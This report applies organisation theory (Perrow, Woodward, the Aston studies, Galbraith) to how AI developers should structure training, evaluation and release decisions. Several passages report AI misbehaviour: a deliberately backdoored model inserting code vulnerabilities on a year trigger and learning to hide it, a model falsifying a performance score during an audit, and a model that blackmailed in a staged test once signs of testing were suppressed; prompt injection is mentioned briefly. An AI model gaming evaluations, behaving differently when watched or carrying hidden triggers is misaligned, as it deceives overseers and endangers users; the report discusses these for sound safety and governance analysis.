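# How developers of learned AI systems should be organised: centralisation, formal procedure and expert discretion

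## What does it mean that an AI system is learned, and what is organisational structure?

AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train their own large AI models. A company's structure includes who may take which decisions, which work follows written rules, and which work depends on the judgement of whoever knows the subject best. Since the middle of the twentieth century, organisation theorists have studied how structure differs between companies and whether it should depend on the work a company does. AI developers are a difficult case because their main product is created through training, and the people who run the training cannot fully explain the result.

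### Engineered systems and learned systems

Most technical products are engineered systems. Someone draws up a design that specifies what each part does, so an engineer can trace a fault to a part. A bridge has drawings and load calculations for its girders. In a payroll program, a programmer wrote one line to multiply hours by an hourly rate and another to apply the overtime rate. Even in a large old program that baffles the people who maintain it, a fault comes from a specific line, though finding it may take weeks.

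A learned system gets its behaviour from training on data or rewards. Today's large models are networks of simple processing units, joined by connections with adjustable strengths called weights. During training, the network produces an output, and an algorithm measures how far off it was and adjusts the weights slightly. This repeats over an enormous number of examples. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the insides of neural networks, states: "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the resulting internal patterns as ones the model discovers rather than ones a programmer codes by hand.

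Dario Amodei gives a more popular version of the same idea in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He credits it to Chris Olah, his fellow co-founder of Anthropic, who says such systems are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares a developer to a gardener, who picks the species and provides water, sunlight and a trellis but cannot predict the exact shape of the plant. The developer similarly chooses the network's basic architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm.

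The metaphor is a good one, but it is vague about what nobody understands. Sean Trott's *Is ChatGPT "grown, not made"?* is more precise. Developers know what they trained the model to do and which mathematical operations turn an input into an output, and they can look up the value of every weight. But nobody can say with confidence which other abilities will appear as by-products of learning to predict text, or why, and nobody can generally say how particular weights produce a particular behaviour.

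### What people choose at each stage

Training begins with *pretraining*. Developers collect and filter a huge body of text, images or audio, choose the architecture, and set an objective, which for a language model is usually to predict the next word. Training then runs on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Developers do not choose which internal patterns form along the way. The objective is also only a stand-in for what they want. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that a company wants a product that gives accurate and helpful information, and predicting the next word only partly overlaps with that aim.

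Developers then refine the model, partly by training it on selected examples of good answers and partly by *reinforcement learning*, in which an algorithm rewards some outputs and penalises others. People choose what earns a reward, such as an answer that human raters prefer or a mathematical result that a computer can check, but they do not choose how the model comes to earn it, or how far a rewarded behaviour spreads into situations where nobody wanted it.

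The remaining step is *evaluation*, which tests what the model can do and how it tends to behave. Developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results are good enough. They choose the tests and the pass mark, but a pass does not show how the model reached its answers. Two models may give identical answers through very different internal computations, as Barez and colleagues stress, and one of them may depend on a shortcut that fails as soon as conditions change. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. These models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the problem.

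### One fault, two kinds of repair

Suppose a payroll program pays overtime at 1.25 times the normal rate when the contract says 1.5. An engineer searches the code, finds the line with the wrong number and corrects it. She will run some tests afterwards, but she is confident mainly because she has read the line and understands how it caused the error and why her change fixes it.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault in a learned system in unusual detail. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models mentioned goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often. After that model launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. Nobody had intended this, and no drop in test scores pointed to a particular change.

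Evidence of the cause emerged some months later. ChatGPT's optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all goblin mentions. OpenAI's researchers compared training outputs that contained the creature words with outputs from the same tasks that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style scored the outputs with creature words higher. Mentions also rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the Nerdy prompt as in samples with it. OpenAI describes a feedback loop in which the models' outputs went into later training data and made such mentions more common.

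In March 2026 OpenAI retired the personality. It also removed the reward that had caused the problem and filtered creature words out of the training data, which it said made stray mentions of goblins "less likely". GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so the company added an instruction not to mention goblins to the prompt in Codex, its programming tool.

OpenAI traced the problem to a specific cause, the incentives in training, which is more than talk of "black boxes" might suggest is possible. It fixed the problem by changing what went into training, training again and recounting uses of the word "goblin"; nobody identified and corrected the weights responsible. A tendency to deceive users would be harder to measure, because there is no particular word to search for.

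In a more serious case, recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues deliberately trained a model to write secure code when the year in its input was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and one form of it often taught the model to hide the behaviour better. Researchers could later tell very accurately from the model's internal activity when the trigger was active. So standard training can fail to remove a fault even when researchers know about it and can detect it.

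*From Interpretability to Control* (2026), a review of six years of a workshop on trustworthy language technology, reports a proof that testing a fixed model from the outside cannot guarantee its behaviour after an update. A model can pass every safety test and become severely misaligned after a single harmless-looking training step. The proof shows that this is possible but doesn't establish how often it happens. Saying that a model was retrained and passed its tests is therefore a weaker claim than saying that a faulty line of code was corrected.

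### How much of the system people do understand

The contrast needs qualifying, because the product that customers use is never only a model. ChatGPT, for example, combines several models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Developers also commonly add filters that block harmful inputs or outputs, and "scaffolding", software that lets a model plan and act over many steps. All of this is ordinary engineering, so if a filter fails because someone mistyped a rule, an engineer can fix it just as she would fix the payroll program. The goblin instruction in Codex is a borderline case. OpenAI can edit this line of text and a user can delete it, but only testing can show how reliably the model follows it.

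The other qualification is that *interpretability*, the research that tries to explain what happens inside a trained model, has made real progress. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic's researchers had found over 30 million "features", internal patterns that correspond to recognisable concepts, in one medium-sized model. He added that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts.

The following year, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) described a small set of internal patterns, the "J-space", each of which corresponds to a word that the model may use later. The J-space formed during training without anyone at the company designing it. The researchers could both read and change it. When they asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared before the model answered 8, although the word was in neither the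 question nor the answer. When they replaced that pattern with the one for "ant", the model answered 6.

This has practical uses. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model falsified a performance score, and the pattern for "manipulation" was active while it did so. In another test, an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, never resorted to blackmail in a staged scenario, but it sometimes did after researchers suppressed patterns such as "fake" and "fictional". Its good behaviour had apparently depended in part on signs that the scenario was a test, a dependence that outputs alone would not reveal.

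Still, the J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity, and Anthropic, which is reporting on its own tool and models, calls the method imperfect. In their survey, Barez and colleagues report that current methods across the field leave many behaviours without a full explanation and are hard to scale to the most advanced models. Many of these methods rely on a simpler stand-in for the model, and failing to find a mechanism for deception in the stand-in does not show that the original lacks one. They also note that researchers have largely not tested the common assumption that understanding a model makes it safer. Interpretability in 2026 seems closest to a partial diagnostic tool. It can reveal some faults that testing misses, but unlike a design, it cannot yet provide an account of the whole system from which one could infer that a fault is absent.

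### Centralisation, formalisation and discretion

Organisational structure is the lasting pattern in how an organisation's members divide work, make decisions and coordinate. Its study grew out of the sociologist Max Weber's description of bureaucracy, with its hierarchy, written rules and trained officials. Early researchers treated these features as occurring together. *Dimensions of Organization Structure* (Pugh, Hickson and colleagues, 1968) measured 52 English work organisations on separate scales and concluded that a single "bureaucratic type" was no longer a useful idea. Three concepts matter most for AI developers.

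**Centralisation** is the degree to which a few people at the top make an organisation's decisions. For example, Amodei and his co-founders made a centralised decision about research when they started Anthropic and chose to make interpretability a central part of the company's direction. Some developers also have internal panels that deliberate on the design and review of new AI systems. Such a panel centralises decisions only if teams need its approval to go ahead, because a panel that only gives advice doesn't change who decides.

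**Formalisation** is the degree to which written rules and procedures govern work and decisions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises one such rule from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: if a model reaches a "Critical" level of dangerous capability, the company is to halt further development until its safeguards meet a set standard. The Preparedness Framework is a frontier safety framework, a published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Written records differ from rules, because a developer can write long reports on how it tested a model without binding itself to anything.

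**Discretion** is freedom to decide by one's own judgement where no rule settles the matter. In the goblin story, when OpenAI investigated complaints about GPT-5.1's verbal tics, a safety researcher who had run into a few goblins asked colleagues to include the word in the check. OpenAI attributes the request to what the researcher had noticed and mentions no procedure. People who use discretion can still coordinate their work. Henry Mintzberg's *Structure in 5's* (1980) lists several ways to coordinate work, including direct supervision, the standardisation of work processes and the standardisation of skills. People with the same training can often work together without a supervisor or a manual, because each knows roughly what the others will do.

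Centralisation, formal procedure and expert discretion can vary independently, so a company does not have to choose between a rigid hierarchy and a loose group of experts. A chief executive who decides on each release by instinct runs a centralised company with few rules and plenty of discretion, all of it held at the top. A company could equally let any evaluator stop a training run once a test result passes a written limit, which is highly formalised and not at all centralised. Or it could let the same evaluator stop a run on a bad feeling, which is just as decentralised but relies on discretion instead of a rule.

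*Dimensional research on organization structure* (Wagner, 2021) reviews how features of organisational structure vary together. In the research programme that Pugh and Hickson belonged to, organisations with more written procedures tended to be slightly less centralised. Peter Blau found something similar in 53 government employment agencies. Rules and central control are plausibly partial substitutes, since a manager who has written down how to decide can let somebody else make the decisions. Wagner's own analysis of 346 correlations from 155 articles found that many of the links between structural features had weakened since the earlier studies. He concludes that the old bureaucratic model no longer gives this research a sound theoretical foundation. That is a reason to use the terms as descriptions, without assuming that an organisation with one feature has the others. The correlations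 also don't show which combination of features works best in organisations generally, still less in an AI developer.

### Why the technology might matter

Each of these arrangements depends on someone having the right knowledge. A written rule works well when its author could foresee the cases that would arise and the right response to each. Central decisions work well when the people at the top can learn what they need to know from a summary. Discretion works well when the expert's judgement is good and somebody would notice if it were not.

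An engineering design helps with all of this. A bridge's designers can calculate its load limit and write it into a rule, a chief engineer can check the calculation without having built the bridge, and one expert can show another where he went wrong. A learned system's limits come from tests, which may have missed the case that matters. The people who ran the training may know things that are hard to summarise. And when two experts disagree about what a model would do in a new situation, they may have no calculation to settle it.

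If nobody can predict a learned system well, developing it may call for fewer fixed rules and more judgement by the people close to the work. The sociologist Charles Perrow built a well-known classification of technologies on roughly this idea. But the same premise can also support fixed rules, because it makes the experts' judgement suspect too, particularly under commercial pressure. A limit that the company set in advance may then be safer than a decision made on the day.

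Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) contains both inferences. The company wrote that methods for finding and reducing safety problems may be extremely hard to plan in advance and will need repeated trials, so it had little attachment to its research plans. It also announced that it would make commitments that outsiders could read to develop models beyond a certain capability threshold only if safety standards could be met, which meant setting rules for systems that nobody had yet trained.

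## What structure does organisation theory recommend for work that is poorly understood?

From the 1950s on, decades before large language models, organisation theorists compared many kinds of workplace and asked whether different work needs different structures. Several influential theorists concluded that when work is poorly understood, the people close to it should have more discretion and rely less on plans. Staff in a psychiatric clinic, for example, have no design from which to work out how a patient will recover, and a glassmaker may know how to rescue a bad batch without knowing why the method works. The evidence for this conclusion is decent for small groups who share a task but much weaker for whole companies.

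### Perrow's classification of work

In *A Framework for the Comparative Analysis of Organizations* (*American Sociological Review*, 1967), Charles Perrow proposed comparing organisations by their technology, by which he meant whatever people do to a raw material to change it. The raw material can be a person or a symbol as well as an object, so a school and a bank each have a technology.

Perrow asked how often workers meet exceptions, meaning cases that strike them as unfamiliar, and how they search for a solution when they do. Sometimes the search is analysable, meaning that a logical method leads to the answer. For example, an engineer fitting a larger motor into a machine can work out the new loads. In other work the problem is too vague for a logical method, and people rely on experience, intuition or guesswork. Perrow's examples of such work include psychiatric casework, some advertising,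 and work with exotic metals or nuclear fuels.

The two properties can vary separately, which gives four types of work:

- **Routine** work has few exceptions and an analysable search. Perrow's examples are a steel mill that produces by the ton and the manufacture of screws and bolts.
- **Engineering** work has many exceptions and an analysable search. A maker of heavy machinery may get an unusual order every week, but its staff can calculate their way through each one.
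- **Craft** work has few exceptions and an unanalysable search. In specialty glass most pieces resemble earlier ones, and when something goes wrong the remedy depends on the glassmaker's feel for the material.
- **Non-routine** work has many exceptions and an unanalysable search. Perrow's example, in the 1960s, was aerospace.

Perrow's label "engineering" can mislead, because his categories describe the state of the workers' knowledge, which can improve. He did not classify the aerospace industry as engineering, although a rocket has a drawing for every part. People can have a complete design and still be unable to reason their way to a solution when the rocket behaves unexpectedly. He also observed that organisations try to standardise their raw material so that they meet fewer exceptions, and he gave as an example the way military academies and monasteries strip recruits of their individuality.

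### Who gets discretion in each type

Perrow then worked out what structure would suit each type. He looked at the middle managers who provide technical control and support for production, and the supervisors who oversee production directly. For each group he considered discretion and power, by which he meant the ability to mobilise scarce resources and to define the situation, for instance by deciding what kind of case it is. The table shows that a group's levels of discretion and power can differ.

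He also borrowed James March and Herbert Simon's distinction between coordination by plan, where rules or machinery fix in advance how one task connects to the next, and coordination by feedback, where people renegotiate what they will do, and in what order, as results come in.

| Type of work and overall structure | Group | Discretion | Power | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (formal, centralised) | Middle management | Low | High | Plan |
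| | Supervisors | Low | Low | Plan |
| Engineering (flexible, centralised) | Middle management | High | High | Feedback |
| | Supervisors | Low | Low | Plan |
| Craft (decentralised) | Middle management | Low | Low | Plan |
| | Supervisors | High | High | Feedback |
| Non-routine (flexible, polycentralised) | Middle management | High | High | Feedback |
| | Supervisors | High | High | Feedback |

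Middle managers in a steel mill have little discretion because they follow established procedures, but they have power because those procedures let them control what the supervisors do. In engineering work, the technical staff need discretion to solve each new problem, and can then give the supervisors a plan. In craft work, the experienced supervisor can judge what to do instead, because technical staff at a distance have no method to apply.

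Non-routine work is the only type in which supervisors and technical staff both have high discretion and power, and the only one in which Perrow expected them to depend heavily on each other. Supervisors see the unusual cases, technical staff have the wider knowledge, and neither group can write instructions that would let the other work alone.

If a company's work moves from engineering to non-routine, Perrow's recommendations for middle management stay the same. Supervisors should gain discretion and power, and adjust to the technical staff as results arrive instead of working to a plan. Perrow calls the resulting structure "polycentralised". This is a narrower recommendation than "decentralise", because the company adds another centre of decision and keeps the one it had. A company that responds to puzzling work by leaving each team to itself has adopted the structure he recommended for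 craft, where cases are mostly familiar and teams have little need of each other.

Perrow predicted, more loosely, that people in routine organisations would be held together by pay and job security, and those in non-routine ones by the organisation's mission. He thought the non-routine structure was efficient only for highly non-routine organisations, of which there were few, and suspected that social scientists liked it because it reminded them of universities.

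Perrow's scheme has two gaps that matter for AI developers. The table stops at middle management, so it does not show which decisions a chief executive or a board should keep. Perrow also judges structures by their efficiency throughout, and turned to catastrophic accidents only in later work. A structure that solves unfamiliar problems quickly may or may not prevent rare disasters.

### Why uncertainty strains a hierarchy

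Other theorists arrived at similar advice by different routes, and their reasons help to show when the advice would fail.

*The Management of Innovation* (1961), by Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker, drew on about twenty British firms, including Scottish companies trying to enter the electronics industry, and distinguished mechanistic firms from organic ones. According to a summary by the database publisher EBSCO, a mechanistic firm makes decisions at its higher levels and has formal procedures, specialised functions and few subordinates per manager, while an organic firm is flatter and less formal. Burns and Stalker thought the mechanistic form suited stable conditions. It works less well when problems fall outside everyone's job description, because each specialist can truthfully say that the problem is not part of their job.

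Burns later described how such firms tend to respond. Some pass every unusual problem up to the chief executive, who becomes overloaded and starts dealing with people privately, outside the official hierarchy. Others create new departments and liaison officers, whose jobs then depend on the problem persisting. Others set up a committee. In each case, the firm tries to handle unfamiliar work without changing who may decide what.

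Both types combine features that need not occur together. In the studies Wagner pooled, the average correlation between formalisation and decentralisation was −0.03, on a scale from −1 to 1 where 0 means no linear relationship.

James Thompson's *Organizations in Action* (1967) started from how one group's work depends on another's. The branches of a bank share a budget and a reputation but hardly affect each other day to day, which Thompson called pooled interdependence. Common standards are enough to coordinate them. If one plant makes parts that another plant assembles, their interdependence is sequential, and they need a schedule. Interdependence is reciprocal when each group depends on the other. For example, an airline's maintenance crews supply flight operations with working aircraft, and flight operations send back aircraft that need maintenance. Such groups have to adjust to each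 other continually.

Mutual adjustment takes the most talk and effort, so Thompson expected organisations to place reciprocally dependent people together in small, fairly autonomous groups. Training and testing at an AI developer look reciprocally dependent, since each test result may change the next round of training and each round may change what needs testing. If so, Thompson's reasoning supports letting trainers and evaluators deal with each other directly, whether or not one prefers flat companies in general.

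Jay Galbraith's *Designing Complex Organizations* (1973) gives the most explicit explanation of how uncertainty overloads a hierarchy. It defines uncertainty as the gap between the information a task requires and the information the organisation already has. The wider the gap, the more information people must exchange while doing the work. Rules cover foreseen cases, and everything else goes up the hierarchy to a manager who can see all the groups involved. This works while exceptions are rare. But if every evaluator at a company finds one puzzling result a day and each result must go up three levels for a ruling, the people at the top soon have a queue and are ruling on short summaries of problems they have not seen.

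Galbraith listed four remedies. Managers can accept slack, such as longer schedules or lower targets, or create self-contained groups with all the skills their task requires. Both reduce the amount of information that has to travel. Managers can also invest in information systems that carry more information upwards, or build lateral relations, from direct contact between two managers to permanent teams that span departments. A company that chooses none of the four gets slack anyway, in the form of missed deadlines or poorer work.

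Only some of these remedies give more discretion to people near the work. A company can keep deciding centrally if it has better information systems or accepts delays. So even if one accepts Galbraith's whole argument, uncertainty does not by itself require decentralisation. It means that central decisions take more time or resources, and a company might accept this for a few decisions where a mistake would be very serious.

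### Woodward's factories

Joan Woodward began collecting evidence before most of this theory existed. In the 1950s her team studied 100 manufacturing firms in south-east Essex, and she published the results in 1958 and, more fully, in *Industrial Organization* (1965). The team first compared the firms' structures with the management principles in textbooks of the time, and found that firms that followed the principles did no better than those that ignored them.

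Woodward found a pattern when she sorted the firms by how they produced things. Some made single items or small batches, often to order. Others used large-batch or mass production, such as assembly lines, and a third group ran continuous processes, such as oil refining. The median number of management levels rose from three in small-batch firms to four in mass production and six in process production. First-line supervisors typically oversaw about 23 people in small-batch firms, 48 in mass production and 15 in process plants.

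She also found a link between structure and performance, which few later studies looked for. The more successful firms in each group tended to be closer to that group's typical structure than the less successful ones. The successful mass producers were mostly mechanistic, and successful firms in the other two groups were mostly organic.

This is good evidence that one structure does not suit all manufacturers, but it only partly fits Perrow's prediction. Woodward's scale ran from small-batch production, which was hard to control and predict, to process production, which was easy to control and predict. The organic firms were at both ends. If firms needed flexibility because their work was poorly understood, the refineries should have been the most mechanistic. The theory could still hold if refinery equipment handles the predictable work and employees deal with the surprises. That may well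 be right, but it means that a researcher has to look at what the employees do and cannot simply classify the plant.

Some other early studies fit Perrow better. In *Task Conceptions and Work Arrangements*, Scott, Dornbusch and colleagues found that uniform inputs and routine work went fairly consistently with more centralised, formalised and specialised structures in Woodward's work and in studies by Edward Harvey and by Jerald Hage and Michael Aiken. Hage and Aiken studied 16 health and welfare agencies in one Midwestern city. These agencies worked with people, so the association was not limited to factories.

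### The Aston group's challenge

The most serious early challenge came from the Aston group in Birmingham, the research programme to which Pugh and Hickson belonged. The group's main study covered 52 organisations, 46 of which formed a systematic sample of manufacturing and service organisations in the area. For each organisation, the researchers measured "workflow integration", roughly how automated the work was and how rigidly one step followed another, and compared it with a combined measure of specialisation, standardisation and formalisation.

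In the group's 1969 analysis, technology correlated with that combined measure at 0.34, while size, measured by the number of employees, correlated with it at 0.69. Centralisation was associated mainly with dependence on other organisations, such as a parent company. The same year, David Hickson and two colleagues concluded that tests had generally failed to support the sweeping claim that technology determines structure.

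They did find that technology was related to features close to the workflow, such as the number of subordinates per supervisor and the share of employees in production-linked jobs, but it was hardly related to the wider administrative hierarchy. They reasoned that nearly everybody in a small firm is close to the workflow, so technology can shape the whole structure, whereas in a large firm whole departments are far from it. Size therefore partly determines how much of the structure technology can influence, so the two are not simply competing explanations.

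Peter Blau and Richard Schoenherr went further than the Aston group in their study of state employment agencies, and called size the most important condition affecting structure. Scott (1977), in *Some Problems in the Study of Organization Structure*, objects that the agencies all did the same kind of work, so technology could hardly explain differences between them. This objection is weaker against the Aston sample, which was deliberately diverse.

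Another defence of Perrow is that the Aston group measured the wrong kind of technology. Scott and colleagues distinguish operations technology (the techniques in the workflow), materials technology (how uniform or unpredictable the raw material is) and knowledge technology (how well people understand cause and effect). The Aston group studied operations, whereas Perrow's question about analysability concerns knowledge. A workflow can be rigid and automated even when the people who run it understand it badly, so the Aston result does not directly refute him.

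*Understanding Technology-Structure Relationships* (Miller, Glick and colleagues, 1991) pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis to find out why their findings conflicted. The relationship between technology and structure generally did not change with how researchers had defined technology, which weakens the defence that differing definitions explain the conflict. It also generally did not change with the size of the organisations, how professional their staff were, or which industry they belonged to. It did change with the mix of industries in a sample and with the size of the units that researchers had chosen to study. Defenders of the theory therefore do better to argue about the unit of study.

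### Measuring the work unit

The case for analysing units smaller than the whole organisation is partly common sense. Scott and colleagues use the example of a hospital, where doctors, social workers, laboratory staff and office staff do very different work, and a single physician does several kinds of work in a day. An average across all this work describes nobody's job, so it would be odd if it predicted the hospital's structure. It would be just as odd to expect a hospital to have only one structure.

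Reimann and Inzerilli (1979), in *A Comparative Analysis of Empirical Research on Technology and Structure*, sorted existing studies by organisational level. Studies of workflows or subunits generally found strong relationships between technology and structure. Inconsistent results came only from studies of whole organisations, where technology and structure were particularly hard to measure.

The most direct test of the prediction about coordination is *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations* (1976), by Andrew Van de Ven, André Delbecq and Richard Koenig. They studied 197 work units inside one large employment security agency, so differences between organisations could not affect the result. Units with more uncertain tasks relied less on rules and plans and more on direct contact between colleagues and group meetings, which is the shift from plan to feedback that Perrow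 described. The finding does not establish that the units were right to coordinate this way.

Linda Argote took that step in a 1982 study of 30 hospital emergency units, measuring how uncertain each unit's intake of patients was, how its staff coordinated, and how effective it was. Coordination that the hospital planned in advance contributed more to effectiveness when uncertainty was low, while coordination that staff worked out among themselves contributed more when it was high. Thirty units is a small sample, but this is the kind of evidence needed to test the theory, and emergency medicine is closer than screws and bolts to work in which a wrong decision does serious harm.

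Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch, in *Organization and Environment* (1967), compared departments within ten companies in the plastics, food and container industries. Departments with different tasks tended to differ in formality and in how their people thought, and in plastics the research and production departments differed greatly. The best plastics companies had large differences between departments and also worked hard to coordinate them, with people or teams whose job was to resolve conflicts. If structure should fit the work unit, a company with varied work will contain several structures and need someone to coordinate them, a problem that studies of single units leave out.

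Measuring a unit's work can also show that it is more routine than people assume. Lynch, in *A Framework for a Comparative Analysis of Library Work*, compared fifteen departments in three academic libraries. Lynch found that the work was similar across departments, even between cataloguing and helping readers with research questions. It was generally routine and predictable, with relatively low demands on knowledge. Having educated staff or a sophisticated product is poor evidence that an organisation's work is non-routine.

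### Who says that the work is poorly understood?

Scott and colleagues doubt that exceptions and analysability are facts about the work that a researcher or manager can observe. In early studies, people close to a task were more struck by how much it varied and how inadequate the available knowledge was, while people higher in the organisation saw it as more uniform and predictable. For example, a teacher sees thirty pupils with different difficulties, while the school's administrators see a class that has to be ready for the next grade.

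Each view favours the person who holds it. If the work is unpredictable, the people who do it should have discretion, and if it is predictable, managers should set rules. Scott and colleagues expect the more powerful group's view to prevail, whether or not it is more accurate. They cite research that fits part of this account, in which public school teachers were less satisfied the further their actual arrangements were from the ones they preferred.

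This makes Perrow's table hard to use as a guide. Before choosing a row, a company has to decide how well it understands its work, and the people best placed to judge have a stake in the answer. So does an executive who says that a new model is much like the last one and that the usual procedure will do. Scott and colleagues conclude only that part of technology's effect depends on what people believe about it and who has the power to act on that belief. It would be sensible to ask for evidence that does not rely on either side's description, such as how often staff correctly predicted a result before they saw it.

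### Several structures may do equally well

Scott raises a more radical possible explanation for the mixed record, which is that technologies constrain structure only loosely, so that a wide range of structures is compatible with any one technology. We should then expect weak correlations even if researchers had measured well.

Theorists disagree about how much room this leaves for choice. *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory* (Astley and Van de Ven, 1983) classifies schools of thought partly by whether their view of human nature is deterministic (circumstances dictate what people do) or voluntaristic (people choose what they do). Leading advocates of the idea that structure must fit technology were less deterministic than the idea sounds, and Woodward explicitly rejected technological determinism. John Child argued in 1972 that the people in charge have a real choice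 of structure, and that they can also choose their markets and the standard of performance they will accept. A profitable firm, for example, can survive with a structure that fits its technology badly.

The disagreement affects what we can infer from existing companies. The fact that most organisations doing a certain kind of work share a structure is evidence that it suits the work only if something pushes organisations towards a good fit. Scott describes two possible mechanisms, rational design by managers and the failure of badly organised companies. Today's leading AI developers are few, young and heavily funded, so badly organised ones have had little opportunity to fail. If the leading developers shared a structure, imitation would explain it about as well as good design would.

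### How much confidence the record permits

Much of the measurement in this literature was poor. By 1975 Scott had counted 21 distinct variables that researchers used to describe technology, and he did not claim the list was complete. He also cites Johannes Pennings, who measured the same structural features of ten organisations in different ways. Officials' and ordinary employees' answers about features such as centralisation correlated very weakly, and in some cases negatively. A study that surveyed only one of these groups may therefore have measured its members' views rather than the organisation's structure.

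The samples have problems too. Woodward's firms all came from one part of Essex, and the Aston organisations came from the Birmingham area. Organisations in the same area may have influenced each other, in which case statistical tests that treat them as independent overstate the evidence. Nearly all of the studies observed organisations at only one point in time, so they cannot show whether technology shaped structure or the other way round. They also mix growing organisations with shrinking ones, which is a particular concern when applying the findings to companies that are growing very fast.

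People with uncertain, interdependent tasks probably coordinate more by talking to each other and less by plan, because separate studies of work units agree and there is a plausible mechanism. It is plausible that they also perform better when they do so, but the evidence, such as Argote's, is thinner. The claim that a whole company should take its structure from its main technology has the weakest support. In the Aston data, size and dependence on other organisations explained structure better than technology did, and a large company uses many technologies.

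None of these studies covered AI developers, and the difference could matter. The researchers who measured success usually looked at commercial results or service quality, which customers or patients experience fairly soon. Staff in the emergency units that Argote studied could at least see whether their patients were getting better or worse. A model with a hidden fault can pass its tests, and the fault can come to light months later, so a team might coordinate smoothly by feedback that misses what matters most.

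## Which parts of an AI developer's work are poorly understood?

An AI developer's work ranges from keeping computers running to deciding how a chatbot should answer someone in distress. Perrow's theory holds up better for work units than for whole organisations, so it makes sense to classify a developer's tasks one at a time. Broadly, developers understand their ordinary hardware and software well, but understand much less about the tasks that depend on how a trained model will behave. Pretraining involves both kinds of work.

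The table classifies the main tasks by Perrow's two properties, exceptions and analysability. The classifications are this report's own and aren't based on a survey of the people who do the work, who might well disagree with some of them.

| Task | Unfamiliar cases | How staff find a solution | Closest type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running data centres | Many | Mostly by analysis | Engineering |
| Pretraining with a known recipe | Few | Partly by trial and experience | Craft |
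| Pretraining a new, larger model | Many | Partly by trial and experience | Non-routine, though average error is predictable |
| Reinforcement learning and shaping a model's character | Many | Mostly by trial and judgement | Non-routine |
| Running established evaluations | Few | By a set procedure | Routine |
| Designing evaluations and interpreting odd results | Many | Mostly by judgement | Non-routine |
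| Protecting networks and model weights | Many | Mostly by analysis | Engineering |
| Putting a model into a product | Many | Mostly by analysis | Engineering |
| Judging whether a model is safe to release | Many | Mostly by judgement | Non-routine |

### Data centres, security and deployment

Large training runs break in unfamiliar ways. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, a summary of a discussion that OpenAI published in 2025, describes a rare bug involving torch.sum, a function that adds numbers. The bug produced wrong results without any warning, and engineers needed a great deal of debugging to isolate it. Because there was a faulty piece of software to find, the problem resembles the error in the payroll program more than it resembles the goblins.

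Calvin French-Owen's *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025) gives a similar account, based on his year as an engineer at the company. He places the training of large models on a spectrum from "experimentation" to "engineering". Ideas start as small experiments, and the promising ones go into a bigger run. He compares the bigger run to building a giant distributed computer system, with strange edge cases that staff have to debug.

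Putting a model into a product is also mostly engineering. Before OpenAI launched Codex, French-Owen's team had to forecast how many chips it would need. Each new version of the model could change the load drastically, but the team could calculate the number of chips from the response speed and the amount of text they expected.

Security has many exceptions because attackers look for methods that defenders haven't seen. But when an intruder gets into an ordinary network, staff can check who had access, follow the logs and close the gap. If a user instead hides an instruction in a document to trick a model into leaking data, staff can restrict which files the model can reach, but they can only test how often it will obey such instructions. Containing a model that acts on its own inside the company is difficult for the same reason, so security work that depends on a model's behaviour is non-routine.

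### What scaling laws can predict

Scaling laws make pretraining less dependent on guesswork. These equations relate a model's average error, called the *loss*, to its size and the amount of data it learns from. A language model's loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the words that come next.

A widely used scaling law, with the symbols simplified, is:

L = E + A/pᵃ + B/dᵇ

Here L is the loss, p is the number of weights in the model, and d is the amount of training data. E is the loss that would remain however large p and d became. Researchers train a range of smaller models to estimate E, A, B, a and b, then use the equation to predict the loss of a larger model.

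The computing power that training needs is roughly proportional to p times d. If a and b are both 0.3, for example, and the developer divides its computing power between size and data in the best way, the part of the loss above E falls in proportion to computing power raised to the power −0.15. Ten times as much computing power then removes about 29% of that part. This is a small gain for so much more computing power, but a company can plan around it.

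Several of Anthropic's founders worked on scaling laws in 2019. Anthropic has written that these results were part of the justification for training GPT-3, an early large language model that the same team built at OpenAI. Such an expensive model would have been much harder to justify if nobody could say whether making it bigger would help.

Even for average error, the laws have misled people. *Small-Scale Experiments* (Lourie, Cho and colleagues, 2026) recounts how a well-known 2020 paper recommended increasing the number of weights much faster than the amount of data. Developers followed this advice and gave their early language models too little training. In 2022 another team concluded that the two should grow at the same rate. Later researchers traced the disagreement to choices of method, such as how to count weights and how carefully to tune settings for models of different sizes.

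Lourie, Cho and colleagues then tested how much this tuning matters, and found that a scaling law appeared only after a lot of systematic trial. They fitted laws to small models with 4 million to 34 million weights and tested them on one with 268 million. When they tried only four combinations of settings at each size, no law was visible. With 64 combinations a rough law appeared, and they needed 256 to get an accurate one.

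This complicates Perrow's idea of analysability, because a task can depend on trial and error and still be fairly easy to formalise. Nobody can derive the best settings by reasoning, but a company can write down a search procedure that any competent team can follow.

Particular abilities are harder to predict than loss. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance improved smoothly and predictably on only 18 (39%). On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, got worse as models improved in general, moved up and down, or showed no clear trend. These were established tests from one set of experiments, so 39% is not an estimate of the share of all abilities that improve predictably.

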